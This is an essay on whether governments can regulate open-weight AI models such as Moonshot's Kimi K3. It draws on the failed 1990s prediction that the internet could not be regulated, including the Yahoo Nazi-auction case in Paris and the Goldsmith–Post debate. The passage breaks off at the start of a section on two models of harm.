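# What the failed prediction of an unregulable internet implies for governing open-weight AI models

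## What open-weight models are and the claim that they cannot be controlled

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer publishes the weights, which are the numbers learned in training that determine what the model does. Most of the best-known AI systems, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT, are hosted models, whose weights stay on the provider's servers while users send requests and get answers. As open-weight models have come closer to the best hosted ones, governments have started to ask whether they could restrict open-weight models. Many people who know the technology well think governments could not. In the 1990s, lawyers and technologists similarly predicted that governments could not regulate the internet, and they were largely wrong.

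### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A model's weights are the numbers that determine what output it computes from an input, such as a question. In training, the developer runs the model on a huge number of examples and adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. This expensive process produces a set of files. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to the Taiwanese news report *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營* (TechNews, 2026), so the whole model fits on a two-terabyte drive from a computer shop.

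Storing the files is much easier than using them. Inference, which means running a trained model to get outputs, takes fast processors with a lot of memory. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) points out that some open-weight models need specialised hardware, while others are small enough to run on a personal device. K3 is one of the large models that need specialised hardware.

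"Open-weight" also means less than "open-source". In the stricter usage that Lambert (2026) sets out in *Open Language Models*, an open-source model comes with its training data and code, so that others can study and reproduce it. Few developers release all of this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. The missing data matters little for control, because the weights are enough to run the model and to make derivative models (versions that someone has modified, compressed or trained further) at a small fraction of the cost of training from scratch.

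Moonshot AI released K3 in two steps, which shows what changes when a developer publishes a model's weights. The company's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* announced the model on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. For those eleven days, K3 was a hosted model, available through Moonshot's website and programming interface. Moonshot could have logged requests, closed suspicious accounts, replaced the model with a corrected version or shut it down. It published the weights on 27 July. 华尔街见闻's *Kimi K3开放日* carried its statement that anyone could now download K3 and deploy it for internal research or in products for the public, with other uses subject to a licence. Moonshot kept control over its own service but had none over copies that others downloaded.

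The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, gave an early official account of this loss in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report President Biden had requested. NTIA explains that developers who publish weights can neither withdraw access nor moderate what people do with the model. They can ask a model host (a site such as Hugging Face that stores weights and offers them for download) to take the files down, but people who already have the files can pass them on by other means. Developers also cannot see what users are doing, which NTIA counts as a benefit too, since a hospital or a bank can use such a model without sending confidential data to anyone. Developers can publish a repaired version but cannot make anybody install it. And people who hold the weights can often remove the safeguards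 that the developer trained into the model to stop it from helping with harmful tasks.

Companies called inference providers fall in between. They run open-weight models on their own machines and sell access. To the customer this looks just like a hosted model, but the company in charge is not the one that made it.

| | Developer's own service | Inference provider | User's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
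| Who can see requests and answers | The developer | The provider | Only the user |
| Who can cut a user off | The developer | The provider | Nobody, at a distance |
| Who decides when to replace the model | The developer | The provider | The user |
| Who can modify the weights | The developer | The provider | The user |

Published weights can fall into either of the last two columns. Much of the disagreement about control comes from people who consider only the last one.

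### Kimi K3 and the dispute of July 2026

Moonshot conceded that K3 trailed the strongest closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol, but reported that it beat every other model the company had tested. K3 was also cheap, and the largest open-weight model yet. Washington reacted in less than a week. On 20 July the news site Axios reported that K3 had revived an effort inside the Trump administration to impose de facto bans on foreign open models. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), published in China's state-run Global Times, relayed the Axios report along with scornful comments from Chinese experts.

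Two days later, according to *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026), the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had built K3 by industrial-scale distillation of Anthropic's Fable, meaning that it had trained K3 on Fable's outputs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then raised the possibility of sanctions. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging the government to leave open-weight models alone. Anthropic did not sign, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also came out against a ban, Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

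The argument about whether anyone could stop Kimi K3 began before Moonshot had published the model's weights. When Kratsios and Bessent spoke on 22 July, the weights were still on Moonshot's servers. Stout described them as publicly available on 23 July, four days before Moonshot published them. By the time *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reported the publication, the argument was a week old. The United States may not have been able to use the days before publication to stop the release, since Moonshot is a Chinese company. China's government had the most direct power over Moonshot, but *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that it has not yet settled how to balance two official positions, its enthusiasm for open releases and its insistence on security and control.

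No American ban followed. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the voluntary testing scheme the White House presented in August left out open models. By mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on its export blacklist over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

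Moonshot has since released a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in the same two steps, first as a hosted model on 23 October and then as open weights on 4 November. As of early December 2026, it is the strongest open-weight model in the world, and Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on 1 December, is the strongest American one, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka measured each model's lag by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched its score on a common index. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Ergo scored 323, which put it 177 days behind. The closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

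An overall score can hide differences between skills, including those that worry governments most. Hedlin cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. In 2024, NTIA had recommended that the US government track this lag. The lag matters because it is roughly the warning time between when an ability first appears in a hosted model, whose provider can still restrict it, and when it appears in files that nobody can recall. For overall ability, the lag was 64 days for K3.1 Pro, measured to the release of its weights, and Raschka finds roughly two to six months for several flagship open releases. A government that can see what the laboratories have not yet released may have more warning.

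### Three claims in one

People who think restrictions are hopeless tend to argue that nobody can recall published weights, that no government can therefore regulate how those weights spread or what people do with them, and that regulation is therefore pointless. These are three separate claims, and each "therefore" leaves out a step.

Nobody can recall published weights, and this is about as settled as anything in this debate. NTIA gives the example of the French company Mistral, which released its Mixtral 8x7b model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator who could take a file down. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models come with "no undo button", and Hedlin writes that there is no "kill switch". They agree on this despite wanting quite different policies. Özcan and colleagues would make open release depend on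 demonstrated safety, while Hedlin wants the US government to spend tens of billions of dollars on American open-weight models. However, the claim covers only weights already published. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro a hundred days after K3. The old copies keep whatever power to do harm they had, but anyone who wants the newest model has to wait for a company to decide to release it.

People who claim that governments cannot regulate the spread and use of weights usually cite history. In *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, the security engineer Alec Muffett lists earlier failed attempts to control the source code of the Unix operating system, cryptography, and copied music and films. He describes only the Unix case in full. AT&T owned Unix, and universities needed the source code for research. AT&T and other vendors supplied it under severe legal restrictions, but the recipients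 largely ignored them and passed copies from hand to hand. This went on from about 1975 to about 1995, when the open-source Linux became a credible replacement. The owners of the proprietary versions began to compete in earnest only in the mid-2000s, which was too late, and most of those versions died out. Muffett thinks AI has moved faster. Less than two years after the first leak of a major company's model, hobbyists were running a model with 671 billion parameters on $1,500 computers.

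Muffett was criticising a report that urged AI companies to protect their secret weights from theft. The lesson he draws from Unix applies only partly to weights that a company publishes on purpose. It applies well to copying, since licence terms could not stop academics from sharing Unix and are unlikely to stop people from sharing K3. Özcan and colleagues mention a recent parallel, in which Chinese military users allegedly worked with Meta's open-weight models although the licence forbade it. The Unix story is much weaker evidence that use cannot be controlled. The people with illicit copies were enthusiasts, who gained "soft power and influence" from them, and Muffett describes no company that openly sold products built on code it had no right to possess. A free and lawful competitor, rather than the illicit copies, ended AT&T's hold on the market. That is a good reason to expect restricted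 models to face substitutes, but it does little to show that the law cannot affect who uses which models.

NTIA explains why developers cannot take weights back, but it does not infer that open-weight models cannot be controlled. The same document lists access restrictions among the steps a government might later need, and it concludes that the evidence available in 2024 was not enough to justify such restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It also notes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well legal tools such as takedown requests can work.

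A government can regulate a model without being able to recall it. Recall would require reaching every copy, while regulation requires changing what enough people and companies do, and many of them are easy to find. Moonshot invited businesses to build K3 into products for the public, and a regulator can find a business that does so through its address, customers or bank account. Hugging Face and the inference providers are easy to find too. Stout, who opposes a ban, calls weights a far harder target than physical equipment but still thinks that rules aimed at services and transactions would have the best chance of surviving in court. MacCarthy, who wants dangerous models outlawed, also expects a US ban to reach model hosts and cloud companies (*US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, 2026). The impossibility of recall implies only that some copies will survive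 any rule, and that a person with a copy and the machines to run it is beyond the reach of every company a regulator could pressure. Establishing how many such people there are, and what they could do with the model, requires evidence beyond the fact that weights can be copied.

The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes in order to disagree, gives the clearest version of the last step, the conclusion that regulation is pointless. Peng says weights spread around the world within minutes of publication, so a US ban "would only stop legitimate American companies and researchers" while bad actors abroad downloaded the files regardless. This is a serious objection, but it assumes that use can be regulated, because the ban in Peng's scenario stops a large group of users, though the wrong ones. An enforceable rule can still fail at its purpose, so whether a ban is pointless depends on what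 it is for. A government should expect little from a ban on downloads if it wants to keep a model away from a foreign intelligence service, but it could get most of what it wants if the aim is to keep the same model out of the products its citizens use every day, even with exactly the same leaks.

Even if Peng had conceded too much and no rule could affect a model's distribution or use, governments could still regulate what developers do before release. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot said it had cut hacking data before releasing K3.1 Pro's weights. The company chose to do this, but a government with authority over it could in principle have required it. Breaking into a computer network is also a crime whichever model helped, and governments can require the network's owner to defend it better.

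None of this proves that any particular control works or that a government should want it. The possible points of control are the sites that distribute weights, the companies and machines that run them, and the places where harm would occur. Which of these remain once weights are public, and how much a rule at each can achieve against people trying to get around it, are empirical questions.

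## Why the internet was expected to escape the law and why it did not

The people who predicted in the 1990s that governments could not regulate the internet had some good reasons, but their most famous text contains little argument for the prediction. On 8 February 1996, President Clinton signed a telecommunications law that made it a crime to expose children to indecent material online. John Perry Barlow, co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, responded with *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (Barlow, 1996). He told the governments of the industrial world that they had no moral right to rule the people who gathered online, nor "any methods of enforcement we have true reason to fear".

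The first of these claims concerns legitimacy and the second feasibility, but people who shared Barlow's hopes often failed to distinguish them. He expected the "guard posts" that China, Germany, France and others were putting up to work only briefly. He also conceded, almost in passing, that people online would continue to consent to governments' rule over their bodies. That was a large concession, because governments can reach people through their physical addresses and, usually, their bank accounts.

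### The case for an ungovernable internet

David Johnson and David Post made the legal argument in *Law And Borders* (1996), which gave four reasons why law normally follows territory. A government has power over the people inside its borders. What people do there mostly affects others nearby, and those others therefore have the best claim to make the rules. A border also gives travellers notice that the rules are about to change. Johnson and Post argued that these reasons do not hold online, because a message costs no more to send across the world than across the street, neither party needs to know where the other is, and a website in Brazil affects Brazilians no more than one in Belgium does.

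Johnson and Post considered the ways a government might respond and expected each to fail. It could inspect traffic at the border, but there was far too much of it, and US customs officials had already given up on anything that arrived by modem. It could install filters, but a determined user could make a connection appear to come from another country. Or it could claim authority over every site its citizens could open, as Minnesota's attorney general had done with foreign gambling pages. Singapore and Iraq could then make the same claim over American companies, and every site would be subject to every country's law at once. To keep out particular material, a government would have to cut its country off from the network or impose its will on all of it. Johnson and Post wrote that control was likely to be futile "at least in countries that hope to participate in global commerce", a qualification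 that people who quoted them tended to drop.

Johnson and Post wanted the internet to have rules made by its users and system operators. They proposed that courts treat cyberspace as a separate place and defer to those rules, much as governments let churches, clubs and stock exchanges run their own affairs. Courts would stop deferring where the rules damaged the vital interests of people who never entered cyberspace.

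A year later another law professor, James Boyle, criticized the popular version of the prediction in *Foucault in Cyberspace* (1997). He identified three grounds for it, each with its own slogan, and called them the "Internet Holy Trinity".

People expected the internet to escape the law for three reasons. The first was its technology. Engineers had built the network to deliver messages despite blockages, so a censor had no central exchange to seize. As the activist John Gilmore is usually credited with saying, "The Net interprets censorship as damage and routes around it." The second was the geographical spread of its users. A reader could fetch a document from five thousand miles away as easily as from five, so much of what people read was outside the reach of any one government. Barlow had summed this up by calling the First Amendment a local ordinance in cyberspace. The third was the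 nature of the content. Stewart Brand's phrase "information wants to be free" meant that copying costs almost nothing and that people who share information still have it afterwards.

Boyle had some sympathy for all three but did not accept the strong version of any. He objected mainly to the picture of law behind them, in which a sovereign issues commands, backed by threats, to the population of a fixed territory. Law of that kind would have trouble with the internet, but governments have other ways to get what they want.

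### Goldsmith's reply and Post's answer

The law professor Jack Goldsmith published the most influential reply, *Against Cyberanarchy*, in 1998. He thought that the "regulation skeptics", as he called them, had exaggerated how new the problem was. He pointed out that everyone who does something online is a person in one territory dealing with people in another, and sometimes harming them. The country where the harm occurs has the same interest in preventing it as if it had arrived by post.

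The sceptics also assumed that each event must have one governing law, determined by where it took place. Goldsmith replied that lawyers had abandoned this idea decades earlier. A country may now regulate conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home, even if this has consequences in other countries. For example, the US Supreme Court had held London reinsurers to American competition law for conduct in London that English law allowed, because it had affected the American insurance market. Overlapping legal claims and spillovers were normal in international business.

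Goldsmith accepted the self-government that Johnson and Post wanted, but only for default rules, which parties may change by agreement. For example, anyone who bought a computer from Dell's website agreed that Texas law would govern claims about the site. Mandatory rules exist to protect people from themselves or to protect third parties, such as someone defamed in an online posting who has never agreed to the forum's rules.

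Goldsmith then turned to enforcement. Tobago can pass a law that binds the whole world, but it can enforce that law only against people who are present or own something in Tobago, people against whom a foreign court will enforce its judgment, and people whom another country will extradite. Foreign courts often refuse to enforce judgments that offend their own public policy, and extradition usually requires that the act be a crime in both countries. Most websites therefore have nothing to fear from most governments, which answers the worry that every website would be subject to every law. But these limits also seem to support the sceptics' claim that regulation is not feasible, because a publisher can move abroad and carry on.

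Goldsmith answered that a government can regulate the foreign publisher indirectly, through people and property at home. It can punish residents who obtain the material, make local internet providers screen it out, or set rules for the hardware and software that receive it. These measures don't stop everyone, but they make the material more expensive and troublesome to get, and Goldsmith argued that regulation generally works this way. He left open how much control they would achieve, which he thought depended on costs and technology that nobody could yet measure. He also did not think that volume alone would defeat governments. Easy online gambling had led American authorities to take gambling more seriously, because there was now more of it.

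Goldsmith argued only that regulation was feasible and legitimate as a matter of jurisdiction and choice of law. He did not argue that it was a good idea, and he set aside constitutional rights, human rights law and the merits of any particular rule.

Post, who had written with Johnson in 1996, replied in *Against “Against Cyberanarchy”* (2002) and called himself "an unrepentant Exceptionalist". He attacked the claim that online dealings are "functionally identical" to dealings by mail or telephone. They are identical in some respects and different in others, and which respects matter depends on the question. For jurisdiction, he thought the important difference was scale. He asked readers to imagine a map with a point of light for every event that has an effect in Singapore. In 1450 the lights would cluster tightly around Singapore. By 1950 they would have spread, but a reader could still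 have drawn the country's borders from them. On a map of online events the lights would be everywhere. He argued that a rule letting a country regulate whatever affects it is tolerable when cross-border effects are unusual, but unreasonable when nearly everything has them. The rule would then also subject nearly everyone, all the time, to laws made by governments they had no part in choosing.

Post's example of settled law failing at a new scale was a 1995 copyright case. A critic of Scientology had posted the founder's writings to an online discussion group, and the copyright owner sued Netcom, the company whose servers had automatically copied the posts and passed them on. Infringement did not depend on whether the copier knew, so on a literal reading of the law Netcom had infringed, and so had every other server in the worldwide system. Judge Ronald Whyte decided that this made no sense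 and held that Netcom was not liable for direct infringement.

Post is right that the old rule did not fit. But what happened next supports Goldsmith more, because an American judge adapted American law to a new kind of company, and nobody deferred to the customs of cyberspace. The map has a similar weakness as an argument about feasibility, because it shows how many events a government might want to regulate but not how many companies it would have to deal with to do so. The map is a much stronger argument about fairness, and Goldsmith's account of enforcement only partly answers it. A bookseller in Seattle may be safe from Singapore's courts, but it loses that safety if it opens an office in Singapore or its owner changes planes there.

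### Yahoo in Paris

Goldsmith and Post argued over a hypothetical bookseller, but a real case reached a Paris court in 2000, after an anti-racism campaigner found Nazi memorabilia for sale on Yahoo's American auction site. French law forbade the display of such objects. The League Against Racism and Antisemitism (LICRA) and the French Union of Jewish Students sued both California-based Yahoo Inc. and its subsidiary Yahoo France.

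On 22 May Judge Jean-Jacques Gomez ordered Yahoo's American company to take all necessary measures to "dissuade and make impossible" access to the Nazi auctions, and ordered its French company to warn users. Yahoo's objections resembled the arguments in *Law And Borders*. Yahoo argued that its servers were in the United States, that it aimed the service at Americans, and that the First Amendment would prevent enforcement there. Its main objection was that no technology could do what the judge wanted. Gomez appointed three experts to test that claim: Ben Laurie, François Wallon and Vinton Cerf, one of the designers of the internet's basic protocols. The County Court of Paris' *Interim Court Order* (2000) sets out their findings at length.

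An internet access provider gives a customer's computer a numerical address from a block that the provider controls, so a website can often trace the address to the provider and then to a country. The French association of access providers told the experts that about 79% of its members' connections used addresses recognisable as French, and a survey had found that 87% of French home users were customers of those members. The product of these figures is about 69%, and the experts estimated that a website could identify roughly 70% of French users. Most of the others were missed for ordinary reasons, such as being customers of AOL, which made them appear to be in Virginia. A smaller group deliberately hid their location by using "anonymizer" sites, which replaced their address with another.

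For users whose address was ambiguous, Laurie and Wallon proposed that Yahoo ask them to declare their nationality. They thought the two methods together would filter out close to 90% of French users. Cerf objected that users could lie about their nationality, that many would resent the question, and that a French order would make Yahoo ask it of people all over the world. But at the hearing he accepted that locating users was feasible in the proportions the experts had given.

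Gomez was more impressed that French visitors to the auction site already saw advertisements in French, which meant Yahoo was already locating them to make money. He added that Yahoo could check the delivery address before a sale went through, and that it already refused to auction human organs, drugs, cigarettes and live animals. On 20 November he gave the company three months to comply, after which it would owe 100,000 francs (about $13,000 at the time) for each day it failed to do so. He did not require perfect filtering, which the experts had told him was impossible. They also warned that their 70% estimate might not hold, since providers were becoming more international and users more protective of their privacy.

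Yahoo removed the Nazi items in January 2001, before any penalty fell due, according to INSEAD's *Business e-Ethics (A)* (2001). Its reasons are less certain than the usual story suggests. Goldsmith and the law professor Tim Wu, in their 2006 book *Who Controls the Internet?*, stress Yahoo's assets in France, including the income from its subsidiary, which the French authorities could have seized. This fits the timing. But Yahoo presented the change as its own decision, and *Yahoo! on Trial* (2001) describes a campaign in the media as well as in court. Later in January, after the removal, King (2001) reported in *Yahoo! Back on Trial Over Nazi Issues* that a group representing concentration camp victims was suing Yahoo's chairman, Tim Koogle, personally for one franc.

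The French order had little force in the United States. Yahoo asked a federal court in California for protection, and the court held that enforcing the French orders would violate the First Amendment, according to the later appeal ruling on Justia. An eleven-judge appeals panel dismissed Yahoo's case in 2006 without overturning that view. Three judges thought the court had no jurisdiction over the French associations, and three others thought the case was premature because Yahoo had already changed its site. According to the ruling, as quoted by Out-Law News, it was "extremely unlikely" that anyone could ever collect a penalty from Yahoo in the United States. France's power over Yahoo therefore came from what the company had in France or hoped to do there.

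In *Yahoo! Brought To Earth*, Goldsmith told readers of the Financial Times that the internet was no more borderless than the telephone, and that the alarm over the order was unfounded. The case supports him on feasibility, because the experts had worked out how Yahoo could block French users, as the judge had asked. But it also gives some support to the sceptics' concern about spillover, since a company that faces one country's rule may find it cheapest to apply the rule everywhere. Yahoo removed the items for everybody instead of blocking only French users, so Americans could no longer buy on the site what American law allowed them to buy. The online service CompuServe had done much the same in December 1995, when Bavarian authorities threatened to prosecute it over pornographic discussion groups. It blocked the groups for its customers worldwide because it had no means of blocking them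 in Germany alone.

### Why companies in the middle made the difference

A French user's request to view a Yahoo auction had to pass through an access provider and a series of routers to reach Yahoo's server. To buy anything, the user also needed a payment firm and a carrier. Nearly all intermediaries like these have staff, equipment or money in some country whose government can threaten to take it away. A government can often find an anonymous seller's bank even when it cannot find the seller. Banks are also far fewer than sellers and have more to lose.

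The law can make intermediaries pay damages for what their users do, require them to remove material after a complaint, or forbid them to deal with people on a list. The usual economic argument for such rules is that the intermediary can prevent the harm more cheaply than anyone else. Boyle doubted that this was generally true of internet providers. He observed that a provider will block too much if it pays for every infringement it misses and nothing for the lawful material it blocks.

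American lawmakers partly shared the worry. Section 230 of the 1996 law that enraged Barlow shielded online services from most liability for what their users posted. Under a 1998 copyright law, a company that hosts other people's material can avoid damages if, among other conditions, it removes infringing copies once the owner complains. A government that can enforce its laws through an intermediary must still decide how much to demand of it, and may leave it alone to protect speech or commerce.

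The obvious way to escape the law is to put the intermediary where no government can reach it. In 2000, a company called HavenCo tried this by setting up servers on Sealand, a Second World War gun platform about seven miles off the English coast whose occupants had declared it an independent country in 1967. HavenCo offered to host almost anything, regardless of the law elsewhere. Few customers came, which suggests that the location of the server was not what mattered. Many of them were gambling sites, and the business failed within a few years.

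HavenCo's failure shows that a server's location gives little protection from the law by itself. Its data reached the world through links to countries with laws, and its customers lived, banked and sold to people in such countries. A gambling firm that moved its computers to Sealand still had to collect its winnings somewhere else. Goldsmith and Wu drew the same lesson. Only customers with no business or property on land to lose could have benefited fully, and they were not a large market. The case does not prove that states will crush any data haven, because no government had to raid the platform, and HavenCo's poor connections and quarrels with Sealand's ruling family contributed a lot to its failure.

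Boyle foresaw in 1997 that governments would work through companies, and he worried that this could let a government do what its constitution forbade it to do directly. Privacy law would constrain a police force that wanted to search everyone's email for pirated songs. But if Congress made internet providers strictly liable for their customers' infringements, as the Clinton administration had proposed, the providers would search the email themselves, and the constitutional limits on the state would not apply to them.

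Technology could serve the same purpose. When members of Congress first proposed the ban on indecent material, engineers who opposed it began developing labels for web pages so that parents could filter what their children saw without a ban. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in 1997, and civil libertarians celebrated. Boyle noticed that the labels had survived, and wondered what China, Singapore or Iran would do with them. Commercial filters were already blocking the sites of the National Rifle Association and the National Organization for Women, often without the purchasers' knowledge. Congress had also required digital tape recorders to block the copying of copies, and telephone companies to build networks that the police could tap.

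Some of Boyle's examples have not held up. He acknowledged that the only court to have squarely considered strict liability for providers had already rejected it, in the Netcom case. He also thought that government purchasing might make a standard of the Clipper Chip, an encryption device for which officials would hold a spare key, but it found few buyers and disappeared. A state's attempt to build its rules into a technology can fail, particularly when people can choose a different product. But his general forecast, that power over the internet would mostly be exercised through private firms and the design of their systems, was more accurate than anything in the *Declaration*.

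### What survived of the prediction

Much of the prediction came true. Johnson and Post said that a determined user could appear to be somewhere else, and users still can. They said that many governments would claim authority over the same site, and the Yahoo case is an example. A publisher with no presence in a country, and no wish to go there, remains largely out of its reach, as Goldsmith had conceded from the start. Barlow never recanted, and in Wired's *It’s Been 20 Years Since This Man Declared Cyberspace Independence* (2016) he was still arguing that the internet's history tends towards independence. Perhaps his best evidence was the copyright wars that began with Napster. The prediction was wrong to infer from all this that governments could not change what most people did online.

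The failure of Barlow's practical claim does not refute his moral one, because a government may be able to do something it has no right to do. Boyle warned that a free speech tradition is in trouble if it relies on regulation being physically impossible and that turns out to be false. People who defend open-weight models mainly by arguing that nobody can stop the models take the same risk.

Each of Boyle's three grounds has a counterpart for open weights, and in each case regulators may lack something that helped them govern the internet.

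Offline use corresponds to the technology of the medium. Although the network could route around damage, Yahoo's customers had to return to Yahoo for every auction and to their access provider for every connection. Someone who has downloaded a model and has the machines to run it can keep using it without returning to its source or to an access provider. It is uncertain how many people are in that position. Users who rent the hardware for a model the size of Kimi K3, or who buy access from an inference provider, still depend on intermediaries.

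Foreign developers pose a problem for governing open-weight models similar to the one that the geographical spread of users posed for governing the internet. France had leverage over Yahoo because the company had a subsidiary in Paris and a market it wanted to keep. American officials can threaten Moonshot, which is in Beijing, only to the extent that it has or wants something in the United States or from American firms. They might do better to act against the American companies that host Moonshot's weights or build products on them, as Goldsmith recommended for offshore publishers. Whether that would affect the people officials are worried about depends on who uses the weights and how easily those users can get them elsewhere.

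Open-weight models most resemble internet content in how freely they can be copied, because weights are files and every copy works as well as the original. The Paris experts could propose a filter for the auctions partly because sellers put the word "Nazi" in their descriptions to attract buyers. People who upload a banned model have no such reason to label it honestly, and they can compress it, train it further or merge it with another model before uploading it. A model host that wanted to obey a ban would first have to recognise the model. Even a host that recognised every copy could do nothing about those already on private drives, so much of the ban's effect would depend on how many people went looking for those copies once the easy sources had gone.

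## How a rule can work when many people evade it

Suppose a government banned an open-weight model and the large model hosts removed it. Someone who still wanted the model would have to find a copy on a file-sharing network, check that nobody had tampered with it, and get it running without the help that companies usually provide. An expert might find this easy. But each step takes time and some carry risk, and a person with only a mild interest may give up at any of them. A rule can therefore reduce an activity a great deal without making it impossible. That may be enough when the harm grows with the number of users, but not when one person with the model could cause all of it.

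### Why most people give up

Tim Wu argued in *Cyberspace Sovereignty?* (1997) that a state could regulate the internet even if some users evaded its rules. He conceded to Johnson and Post that no state could control online content perfectly, since a user behind a national filter could telephone an internet provider abroad or encrypt messages. But he thought both methods took too much money or expertise to matter for most people, and that China and Singapore had already managed to limit what ordinary users did. He also imagined a law requiring every browser in a country to include filtering software. He expected pirated browsers to spread, but thought the law would still make the state's rules harder to escape.

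The law professor Lawrence Lessig, who had criticised Johnson and Post in *The Zones of Cyberspace* (1996), stated the principle more generally in *Code v2* (2006). He argued that effective control may be possible even where perfect control is not. "Locks can be picked," he wrote, "but that does not mean locks are useless." People can hide what they do online, but this takes time or money and most won't bother.

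By 2012, free tools such as Tor, which disguises a user's connections, had made it much easier to get past a filter than Wu had assumed. Yet few people used such tools, even in authoritarian countries, the law professor Derek Bambauer wrote that year in his essay *The Myth of Perfection*. He gave three reasons why imperfect censorship still works. Using a circumvention tool can attract police attention. Most people use standard software and find it a nuisance to install and update anything else. And a government usually wants to keep most of its citizens away from certain material, which doesn't require eliminating it.

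Bambauer's point about ordinary users applies to open-weight models too, since many people will use whatever AI comes with their phone or office software. His point that evasion attracts attention applies less well, because a censor watching the network may notice a connection to Tor, but a person running a model at home need not send any traffic. That person is most likely to be noticed when downloading the files or, later, when using the output.

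Having to repeat the effort also wears people down. A reader behind a national filter must find a new tool whenever the censors block the old one. If a tenth of the remaining users gave up each month, about 28% would be left after a year. A rule on open-weight models is less able to discourage people this way, because someone who already has a model and can run it at home rarely has to repeat the effort of getting it.

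Evasion may also require no persistence if somebody else does the work. Kerr (2007), in *Enforcing Law Online*, notes that millions of Americans gambled online although every state prohibited it, and that about two thousand gambling sites earned around $6 billion from them. The gamblers needed no special skill because the sites had a financial reason to make playing easy. Similarly, people could use a banned model without special skill if an enthusiast turned it into a simple app. But anyone who offers an app to the general public is usually easy to find.

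### Elephants and mice

In *Elephants and mice revisited*, the law professor Peter Swire (2005) compares large organisations with major operations in a country to elephants. They are powerful, but they cannot hide and will probably have to obey the law. Mice are small and mobile, like pornography sites or people who distribute pirated songs. They can move abroad, or reopen on another server as soon as they lose the first. Any one mouse is hard to stop, and there are usually many more. Swire thought that the internet's pioneers had mice in mind when they said that national laws would have little effect.

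Yahoo was a large company that French authorities could easily find and regulate. Hugging Face and the large cloud firms that handle open-weight models are in a similar position, while a hobbyist who shares copies from a home computer is small and hard to find. All of them may hold identical files, so the same model can be easy to regulate in one place and nearly impossible to regulate in another.

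American export controls on encryption software had the most effect on people who used whatever their browser contained and the least on people who went looking for secrecy. Programmers had said from the start that such controls were silly because code crosses borders freely, and Lessig agrees that the controls did not stop it from doing so. Technically skilled people could get encryption from many places. But Netscape and IBM would not sell software that broke American law, and Lessig concludes that the rules substantially held back the development of products with encryption built in.

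### When enforcement is likely to succeed

In a review, the law professor Orin Kerr said he thought Goldsmith and Wu's *Who Controls the Internet?* had refuted the claim that law never works online but had not explained when it does. He also thought they had chosen favourable examples. Several involved companies such as Yahoo, and in others the law needed only modest compliance to work.

Kerr listed counterexamples. Outsiders frequently attacked every computer on the internet, but federal prosecutors charged only 94 people under the main American computer crime law in 2004. About two-thirds of all email was spam. The man who released the Love Bug virus in 2000 caused billions of dollars of damage, but the United States could not extradite him because the Philippines had no law against releasing a virus. Most of the offenders on Kerr's list are mice. Swire admitted in 2005 that his 1998 list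 of internet law problems had largely missed cybercrime.

Kerr proposed four factors that help predict whether a law will work online, one of which is whom it regulates. Businesses are easier to regulate than individuals, and members of the public are easier to influence than dedicated wrongdoers, who may find a way round a new measure. For open-weight models, this favours rules for model hosts and inference providers over rules for what people do on their own machines.

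Whether a rule works also depends on what it costs to enforce and whether enforcement is politically possible. A government can bring a few more lawsuits, or it can rebuild the whole network as China did, which Kerr thought achieved the most compliance but did extreme social and economic harm. Orders to a limited number of companies that host or run open-weight models would cost far less than searching private computers, but the letter from Nvidia, Microsoft and others in July 2026 shows that even those orders would meet powerful opposition.

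Political limits can also change quickly. Lessig points out that the United States enacted the Patriot Act 45 days after the 11 September 2001 attacks, although officials had written most of it long before. Drawing on the law professor Jonathan Zittrain's work, he expected a destructive enough computer worm to have a similar effect on internet regulation. A disaster involving an open-weight model might also make strict controls popular, but by then people would already have copies of the model that caused it.

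A third factor is which side is ahead technically. Kerr describes how copyright owners put digital locks on their works, users wrote programs to break the locks, and the owners then persuaded Congress to ban the programs. Because the lead can change, he thought people could accurately judge an online law's success only for the near term. Users of open-weight models have an advantage that a new technique cannot easily remove, because better safeguards in the next model do not affect copies of the last one.

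The remaining factor is how much compliance the law needs to work. Copyright needs only modest compliance, because owners can tolerate some piracy as long as they sell enough to make creating new work worthwhile. Kerr thought that Chinese censorship needed much more, and would fail if millions of people got round it. Bambauer thinks it is generally enough to limit what the average user sees in ordinary browsing. They may both be right, because the amount needed depends on what the censors are trying to prevent. Millions of people with Tor do little to make a subject common knowledge in a country as large as China, but they could matter a lot if a small group can organise a protest.

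How much compliance a rule on open-weight models needs also depends on its goal. It needs the most when it is meant to prevent harm that one person with a copy of the model could cause.

### Two models of harm

Two simple models show how much this matters. They are illustrations, and their numbers are not estimates of any real risk.

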